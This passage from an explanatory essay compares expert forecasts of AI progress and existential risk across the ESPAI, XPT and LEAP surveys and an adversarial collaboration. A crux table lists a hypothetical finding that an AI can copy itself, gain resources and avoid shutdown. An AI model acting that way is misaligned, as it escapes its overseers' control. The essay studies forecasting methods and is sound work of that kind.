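| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

(The medians in the first row differ from the final tournament medians because not everyone answered this survey.)

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they assumed AGI and covered a longer period. The superforecasters' median rose more than tenfold under those assumptions. Someone who had chosen a low number just to express disbelief would have had little reason to raise it that much.

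The groups also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. After the debate, both still thought the danger deserved attention, though their probability estimates remained far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so their records so far don't favor either side.

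### The tournament's 3% and the survey's 5%

The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% median on the ESPAI's 100-year question. But the two studies differ in almost everything, not only in how long people reflected, so we can't conclude from the similar figures that long reflection makes hardly any difference to researchers' answers.

| | ESPAI, 100-year question (2023) | XPT, AI experts (2022) |
|---|---|---|
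| Median | 5% | 3% |
| Answers | 655 | 29 |
| Period | The next 100 years | Until 2100, or 78 years |
| Event | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
| Participants | Authors at leading AI venues who answered an email | People with relevant expertise who volunteered for a long tournament on threats to humanity |
| Time spent | About 15 minutes on the whole survey | Typically dozens of hours on the whole tournament |
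| Reward | The same payment for any answer | Prizes for explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts |

The tournament's figure should be lower because its question covers a shorter period and a narrower event. A world in which everyone survives but machines rule forever would count only in the ESPAI. The choice of participants probably raises the tournament's figure. In the year before it, 44% of its experts (in all fields) had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risks, and few authors at machine-learning conferences had done so. Because of these differences, comparing the two figures cannot show whether reflection raised the estimates, lowered them or left them unchanged.

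The 3% median is also imprecise. The 29 experts' answers varied so much that a similar group of the same size could easily have had a median of 1% or 10%.

The superforecasters put in the same kind of effort as the experts and ended up at about one in 260. Careful thought can evidently lead to either figure, so even if we knew that researchers had considered their answers, we wouldn't know which answer to trust.

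### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for worry, or that the experts had rarely talked to a thoughtful skeptic. To find out, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to understand why. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

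The organizers wanted two groups who disagreed strongly. They chose 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the other group, they looked for 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, who were likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The search for this second group started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

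The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarize the other's view. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

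| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start: median | Start: range | End: median | End: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points, nearly all of it because the worried group came down. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. By the test of direction, the group seems not to have allowed for the other side's arguments, but three of the six gave a different reason. GPT-4 had just come out, governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, and these participants now expected better policies. One of them, who went from 21% to 18%, admitted to not having really included regulation in the original estimate. That is a large omission, and it suggests that even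 people who know the subject well can have gaps in their reasoning that they notice only when made to go over it again.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. We would expect roughly this balance from people who had already heard the main arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues had everyone list the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. The skeptics' summaries did leave out at least one argument, a worried participant's point that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

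Many participants had little faith in their exact figures. One in the worried group called theirs a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a skeptic considered all long-range forecasts of this kind very unreliable. Yet nobody switched groups. So although few would have claimed a considered belief about the exact number, they had one about the rough size of the risk, in the sense that they had reasons, understood the objections and didn't change their minds.

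Strong disagreements often survive adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for instance that each theory had evolved a little.

Arguments might change ESPAI respondents' estimates much more than they changed these participants', because most ESPAI respondents haven't written a defense of their number or made a career of the subject. The organizers also deliberately chose participants whose views were far apart. At the start, nobody's estimate was between 3% and 4%, and there was no cluster around the survey's median of 5%.

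### Which questions divided them

The two groups also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates and which time would settle by 2030. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If a skeptic would be terrified by some event but is sure it won't happen, waiting to see tells them almost nothing. From about 250 ideas, Rosenberg and colleagues picked the most promising and asked everyone how likely each event was and how they would estimate the risk if it happened. They then calculated what each person's estimate would have to be if it didn't. These are the medians for a few of the events:

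| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens | Worried group: if not | Skeptics: if it happens | Skeptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
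| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The first event was one of the best cruxes because skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether it had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5. Faster economic growth, which people often treat as a sign of how dangerous AI is becoming, would have made no difference to the typical member of either group.

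Each group would also be strongly influenced by its own peers. The typical worried participant would drop to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and the typical skeptic would rise to 1% if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that part of each estimate rests on trust in colleagues and not on arguments the person has checked. If the same is true of ESPAI respondents, a thousand answers may contain far fewer independent judgments.

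The groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. Both were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The worried group saw a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most lives miserable, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. The groups are therefore closer than the 20% and 0.12% suggest, because the skeptics expected much of the same harm but thought it would come later and expected people to survive it.

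The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* attributes the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. People seldom abandon a starting point like that because of a single argument. Many AI researchers may also have one, which could give them a stable leaning towards hope or worry long before they estimate anything.

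### A better-designed test

Political scientists have a standard method for finding out what people would think if they had time and information. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the late 1980s, researchers survey a random sample of a population and invite the respondents to spend a day or more on the subject. The participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they take the survey again. In the best versions, a comparison group takes both surveys without the discussions. Fishkin's laboratory used the method in a 2023 project with Meta to poll members of the public about AI chatbots, but there is no well-known deliberative poll of AI researchers.

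Apart from Field's small experiment, none of the studies above had a comparison group. This matters because researchers' answers seem to vary a good deal even when nobody argues with them. Their 2016 and 2019 answers to the long-run value question, for example, had a correlation of about 0.43.

AI Impacts could add a deliberative poll to a future ESPAI by inviting a random subset of respondents to a weekend of discussion and asking the rest to answer again a week later. Answers to the general extinction question have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.43 here too, the typical change from one answer to the next would be

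23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.43)) ≈ 25 points

With 300 people in each group, the difference between the groups' average changes would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the poll could reliably detect a discussion effect of about 6 points. Detecting smaller effects would take more people, and getting even 300 AI researchers to give up a weekend would be expensive. If the discussion group's answers changed no more than the comparison group's, in either direction, researchers' quick answers would be a fair guide to what they think after reflection. If discussion moved the average by 10 points, the published figures would mostly describe what researchers think before they have heard the arguments.

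## What experts say when accuracy is rewarded

AI Impacts pays ESPAI respondents the same whatever they answer. If it paid more for accurate answers, respondents would have a reason to think for longer. Anyone who gave a very high or very low number to make a point about AI would also earn less.

Experiments on other topics suggest that rewards discourage posturing more than they improve reasoning. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by about 60%. When they also paid people a little for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the original gap evidently came from people who knew the right answer but didn't give it, or who didn't know the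 answer.

In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested how rewards affect reasoning. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people usually get wrong, including one on anchoring. Some students could earn more than a month's income by answering well. The high stakes made them take about 40% longer, but they made nearly as many mistakes. If AI researchers are similar, paying for accuracy would make them less likely to exaggerate but might do little to reduce the effects of question wording.

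### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that people expect their best score when they report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a researcher believes that an event has a 5% chance. The table shows how their score depends on the number they report.

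| Reported chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score the researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0700 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

The last column weights the two possible scores by the researcher's own belief. For a report of 20%, that gives 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.07, which is worse than the 0.0475 they expect from an honest answer. In general, someone who believes the chance is *q* and reports *r* expects a score of

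*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

Only the second part depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *q*.

Because that part is a square, the penalty for misreporting a very small probability is tiny. Suppose the payment is $100 minus $100 times the score. A researcher who believes 5% and reports 20% loses $2.25 on average. One who believes one in a million loses 25 cents by reporting 5% and one cent by reporting 1%. The Brier score would therefore do little to stop people from writing 1% or 5% when they mean "hardly any chance".

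Prizes for the best forecasters can reward exaggeration. If 100 people think an event has a 5% chance and 99 of them say so, the last person can say 0% and get the best score 95% of the time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in the LEAP white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

### When nobody can check the answer

A scoring rule can reward accuracy only once the outcome is known. Someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2050 would have to wait decades to be paid, so the payment gives them little reason to think harder today.

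Extinction is a worse case, because forecasters can collect their reward only if it hasn't happened. An ordinary accuracy reward would therefore encourage them to put the risk of extinction from AI at 0%, whatever they believe.

One alternative is to compare people's answers with those of other forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such "intersubjective" measures among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. The XPT did this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that the best way to predict careful people's conclusions is to weigh the evidence as they would.

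This can also reward people for hiding what they believe. A researcher who has found a new reason to put the risk at 40%, but expects everyone else to say 5%, will earn more by saying 5%. If the whole group makes the same mistake, nobody is penalized. People may also misjudge the group, as the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey did.

LEAP uses a related method for some of its questions. Where no reliable data will exist, the panelists themselves will estimate the true value on the date in question, and LEAP will score the earlier forecasts against that estimate. Panelists can estimate the value well if they can observe most of the relevant facts by then. The method works less well if they still disagree about what the question means.

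### Experts who answer every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a series of monthly surveys, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public for comparison.

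Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations.

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and another proper scoring rule for quantities, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI. Panelists usually give three figures for a quantity, and the lowest should have a 25% chance of being too high. For that figure, the rule penalizes an overestimate three times as much as an underestimate of the same size. If a panelist believes the figure should be 9%, raising it slightly brings a 25% chance of losing three units and a 75% chance of gaining one. These cancel out on average, so the panelist has nothing to gain by moving it.

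The panelists put effort into their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, compared with about 15 for ESPAI, which has many more questions. The LEAP figure is probably too low, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and Murphy and colleagues excluded only two experts for rushing through surveys with hardly any explanation.

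Rewards are only one possible reason for this effort. Panelists also see past data and background information, know that more surveys are coming, and have to explain their forecasts. Any of these could change an answer, and because all the experts get the same treatment, LEAP can't isolate the effect of the money. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karger and others in which proper scoring rules produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive did, but that study didn't test long-range forecasts about AI.

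The institute sought out about 4,000 people in the four fields, and 280 of them, or 7%, joined the panel. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave that group less weight to correct for this, and the overall results hardly changed. They couldn't correct in the same way for an unusual interest in forecasting, which may be common among people willing to make forecasts every month.

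The institute has also begun to repeat questions. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. This is weaker evidence of settled views than it appears, because most forecasts were probably close together. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of one point, about half the participants would stay within one point even if their two answers were unrelated.

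### LEAP's dates and the ESPAI's

In LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median probability was 80%. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

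The institute's headline for this result gives 2050 but omits the assumption, which makes the date look too early. For an overall chance of 50%, the chance under the assumption has to be 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats several medians as if one person had given them all.

The ESPAI's nearest question is the one about HLMI, but the two differ in several ways:

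| | ESPAI, HLMI (2023) | LEAP, AGI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard to beat | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human labor |
| What has to happen | Such machines exist | Such a system is on sale and most LEAP panelists agree that it is AGI |
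| Respondents | Authors at leading AI venues | AI policy specialists, computer scientists, industry staff and economists |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | About 2057 |

LEAP's date is about ten years later than the ESPAI's, although several of these differences should make it earlier. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the other tasks and can cost more than people do. Its experts also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress, and they gave years for fixed probabilities, the question format that produces earlier dates in the ESPAI.

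More careful thought could explain this, but other explanations are possible. AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it exists, and experts might argue about that for years after the first such system appears. The mix of experts could also matter, although computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. The accuracy prizes probably don't explain it, because the project lasts three years and can't pay anyone for being right about 2050.

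Comparing the two surveys therefore can't show what rewards do. AI Impacts could find out by promising a random half of its respondents a bonus for accuracy on milestones due within two years, while still varying the question's wording. If the bonus brought answers to the two wordings closer together, lack of effort would explain part of the original difference. If the difference stayed the same, paying for accuracy wouldn't make answers less dependent on wording.

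### Estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP surveyed its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimate at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. For 2100, the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

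The median of 5% on the ESPAI's 100-year question falls between those two figures, but the ESPAI and LEAP questions cover different events. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count only in LEAP, and a permanent loss of human power in which nobody died would count only in the ESPAI.

The XPT allows a closer comparison because it also rewarded accuracy and had a question about the same event. Despite the rewards, its AI experts put the chance by 2050 at 5%, compared with 2% for LEAP's experts. Their estimates for 2030 were almost the same, at 0.35% and 0.3%. The four years between the two projects may explain some of the difference for 2050, as may LEAP's inclusion of many economists and policy specialists.

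LEAP's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, focused on possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Like the catastrophe estimates, these forecasts depend on how panelists interpret "slow" and "rapid", terms that had already caused a dispute.

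### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched AI's actual progress. On average, experts predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

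The first version of the white paper, from November 10, 2025, presented these results as probabilities, with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Four days later, the blogger Yarrow Bouchard posted *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) on a forum for effective altruists, objecting that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. Bouchard argued that someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that described their view, and that calling so much progress "slow" might make fast progress seem more normal.

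Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, defended the question. He pointed out that panelists were predicting the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" would still be the right choice if progress fell short of all three. He also argued that if the framing had a large effect, the answers should conflict with those to LEAP's other questions, some of which allowed for very little progress, and he doubted that they did. The average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most panelists didn't seem to find it a wildly ambitious minimum. But he accepted that the question could have been phrased better and that the report's summary of it was slightly inaccurate.

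Bouchard replied, correctly, that nobody can measure a framing effect from a single version of a question. If the ESPAI had asked only about tasks, AI Impacts couldn't have known that asking about occupations would move the date by 69 years. Tereick's comparison with other questions could reveal a large distortion, but measuring it would take a second version with a slower scenario.

Connacher Murphy, the white paper's lead author, said in a personal capacity that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, which can also make answers worse. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI, so two panelists could give the same answer about it while expecting very different futures.

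On November 20, Bouchard raised a separate objection, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *q*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

One panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. Another might give it a 5% chance, and expect 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Both should predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", although the first thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the second does. A panelist's prediction equals their own probability only in special cases, such as when they expect the whole panel to be right.

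Panelists could also reasonably have answered in other ways. The first of these two might have written 20%, their own probability of rapid progress, or 10%, the share of votes they thought most likely. LEAP scores such predictions by squared error, so 23% has the best expected score. But to find it, a panelist had to notice the unusual wording and do this calculation after reading several pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

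Murphy argued that asking about the panel's choice lets LEAP reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, but LEAP can count its members' votes. Murphy also defended describing the results as probabilities, as long as the report added "best matching". This is correct in a sense, because the expected share of votes for "rapid" is also the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for it. But most readers would take "a 23% chance of rapid progress" to mean the chance that AI will progress rapidly.

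By December 2, after further criticism from Bouchard and a blogger known as titotal, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixed the description, but it can't show which question each panelist had in mind.

The scenario question was one of 18 in the first three surveys, and many of the others had clearer outcomes. But the institute also had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because many people had misunderstood it. A reward gives panelists a reason to read more carefully, but those who still misread a question will put more effort into answering the wrong one. The reward also made the scenario question harder to understand, because LEAP needed an outcome to score and used the panel's votes.

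Murphy says that LEAP includes its own framing tests. If those tests cover questions that can be settled within a year or two, they could show whether experts who expect a reward for accuracy still answer differently when the wording changes.

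## Whether the forecasts came true

ESPAI respondents earn nothing extra for accuracy, but the survey has included questions about narrow milestones since 2016, and AI has now reached several of them. Comparing the forecasts with the actual dates gives indirect evidence about what researchers believe. If researchers mostly expect AI to master tasks in the order it actually does, their answers draw on real knowledge of the field, even if they made up each number on the spot. But if nearly all of them expect AI to master one kind of task much later than it does, they share an error that averaging thousands of answers won't remove.

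### Seven milestones

The table gives the year by which the forecast combining both framings reaches a 50% chance. The figures for 2016 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | ChatGPT (November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2033 | November 2025 |
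| Build a payment-processing website | Not asked | By 2028 | Around 2025 |
| Find and patch a flaw in widely used open-source software | Not asked | By 2033 | August 2025 |
| Run a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | Not asked | 2042 | An AI-written paper passed review at a conference workshop in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Partly reached |
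| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The largest miss among the 2023 forecasts is the last one. The question mentions problems "such as the Millennium Prize problems", seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, about 24 years before the forecast date.

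The question also requires the system to solve the problem "without more input from humans" once it has the list. If mathematicians suggested an approach or corrected the system, the result doesn't strictly meet the milestone. But the forecast would be right only if AI developers needed until about 2050 to do without that help. The question is only about feasibility, so the milestone could be met before a lab has solved a problem this way.

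A forecast of 2050 still left some chance of a solution by 2026. If a solution were equally likely each year and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 27 years, it would be about 7% after three. The 2023 forecast for HLMI has nearly this shape, with 10% after four years and 50% after 24. So respondents as a group probably saw a small chance of what happened, and events that unlikely sometimes occur.

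The theorem question is harder to settle. It requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems as well. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't meet that last condition, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture.

The Putnam question is clearer because it requires only that AI perform as well as the best human entrants. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to match the best entrants around 2050.

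All three computing milestones include the condition about human input. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, met it most clearly. The competing systems had to work without human help. Besides the flaws the organizers had planted, they found 18 real ones and wrote patches for 11. There is no single event like this for the payment website. By 2025 several companies sold coding agents that could build such a site from a written description, although customers usually gave further instructions during the work.

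The machine-learning paper came from a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. The system wrote papers on its own, people chose three to submit to a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the conferences that host them, and Sakana judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. So this paper didn't meet the ESPAI's standard either. But it came less than two years after respondents had predicted that the milestone was 19 years away, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

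Whether the essay milestone counts as reached can depend on the judge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that experts in mid-2022 thought this milestone was years away, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached it within months. But Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts in February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, counted it as not yet reached.

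### Why mathematics came as a surprise

The ESPAI's respondents had a reason to expect slow progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI systems already beat people on some tests of language and image recognition but still trailed them in competition mathematics. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents expected this pattern to last, and predicted that AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematics problem. Nine months after the survey, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

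Respondents evidently knew what AI could and couldn't do at the time, but they wrongly assumed that it would stay bad at the same things. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the average forecast for publishable theorems, excluding extreme values, barely changed from 2022 to 2023, although language models improved greatly over that time.

People with more reason to think carefully also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an earlier forecasting exercise about MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters predicted that the best AI model would solve 12.7% of them by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model solved about 50% of the problems that month.

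LEAP's panelists were closer, but they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance. AI solved one little more than a year after they made these forecasts.

These results don't show that researchers expect every milestone too late. In 2026, a forecast of 2050 can be proved wrong only if the milestone arrived early, so any list of distant milestones with known outcomes consists entirely of early arrivals. The mathematics surprises are also closely related, so counting each one separately overstates the number of independent mistakes. A fairer test would cover every milestone in a survey, including those AI has not reached.

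### Whether tasks fell in the expected order

Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts for all 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, using the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing. Those answers implied that AI would reach about nine milestones by February 2023, and by Levermore's count it had reached ten. Respondents had been too pessimistic about writing and programming and too optimistic about games and robots, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

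The forecasts got a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. To calculate it, Levermore rounded the chance of each milestone down to the nearest figure the survey had asked about:

| Forecast chance after rounding | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

A milestone with a 10% forecast adds 0.9², or 0.81, if AI reached it and 0.1², or 0.01, if not. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way. The average is

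(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore tested whether researchers knew which areas would advance fastest by shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random. The test gives only weak evidence that they did. The score worsened to 0.31, but that was from a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance, which is the share of milestones that AI actually reached, would also have scored 0.21.

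Rounding discards some of what respondents knew, so a direct comparison of the milestones is useful. Pairing each of the ten milestones AI had reached with each of the 22 it hadn't gives 220 pairs. Respondents' median date for a 50% chance was earlier for the reached milestone in 105 pairs, later in 57 and the same in 58. They put more pairs in the right order than in the wrong order, but with only 32 milestones, this could be luck.

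The judgments about which milestones had been reached are also uncertain. Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Counting the history essay as reached would worsen the score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Later events suggest that researchers were better at predicting the order in which AI would accomplish tasks than how far apart in time the tasks would fall. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good history essay before it got a top Putnam score, and in 2023 they expected it to build a payment website before it solved a famous mathematics problem. Both orders were right, but the gaps were much shorter than expected. Researchers expected 24 years between the essay and the Putnam score, and the actual gap was about three. They expected more than 20 years between the website and the mathematics problem, and the actual gap was about two.

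Respondents were less accurate when comparing mental and physical work. In 2023, they expected machines to wire a new house ten years before solving a long-standing mathematics problem, but machines solved such a problem first. Overall, their answers show some knowledge of which tasks are harder for AI. We would expect this if informed people formed their estimates on the spot, but also if they had thought their forecasts through and were mistaken about how fast AI would improve.

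### Which framing came closer

Respondents give earlier dates for HLMI under the fixed-probabilities framing than under the fixed-years framing. If one framing's forecasts consistently proved more accurate, its answers would be the better guide, whatever respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues wrote in both 2016 and 2023 that nobody knew which was more accurate. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the fixed-years framing, ten years, hadn't passed by 2023. No comparison of the two appears to have been published since then.

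The Putnam milestone shows what such a comparison would involve. These are the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), with the years converted to dates:

| Framing | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2051, 90% by 2071 |
| Fixed years | 5% by 2026, 20% by 2036, 50% by 2066 |

AI reached the milestone in 2025, and the error both groups shared was much larger than the difference the framing made. The fixed-probabilities group's date for a 50% chance was about 26 years too late, and the fixed-years group's was about 41 years too late. Both groups thought success by 2026 was very unlikely. The fixed-years group gave it a 5% chance, and the fixed-probabilities group must have put it below 10%, since it gave a 10% chance of success by 2031.

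One milestone is also not enough to tell which framing is better in general. The framing with earlier dates will look more accurate whenever AI reaches a milestone sooner than expected, and less accurate when progress is slow. The fixed-years framing might do better on robots and games, where Levermore found that progress had lagged.

The two framings differ less for near-term tasks than for HLMI. For 15 of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer was a 50% chance in exactly ten years. The fixed-years group gave a lower chance for that date on seven of the 15, the same chance on five and a higher one on three. According to Levermore, AI had reached six of the 15 by February 2023. The fixed-years group had given those six an average chance of 47.5%, close to the other group's 50%.

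The ten years ended in mid-2026, so AI Impacts could now score both framings on all 32 milestones. Several of the outcomes are debatable, so it would have to judge them without looking at the forecasts. If the two framings scored about equally, averaging them, as the ESPAI does, would be reasonable.

### How the tournament's forecasts did

The XPT tests whether more careful forecasts are more accurate. Its participants spent months on their answers, debated them and had money at stake. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared these with the forecasts. On four measures of AI progress, participants had given low probabilities to what happened:

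| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress despite months of thought and debate. The experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The gap could mean that the experts knew more about AI.

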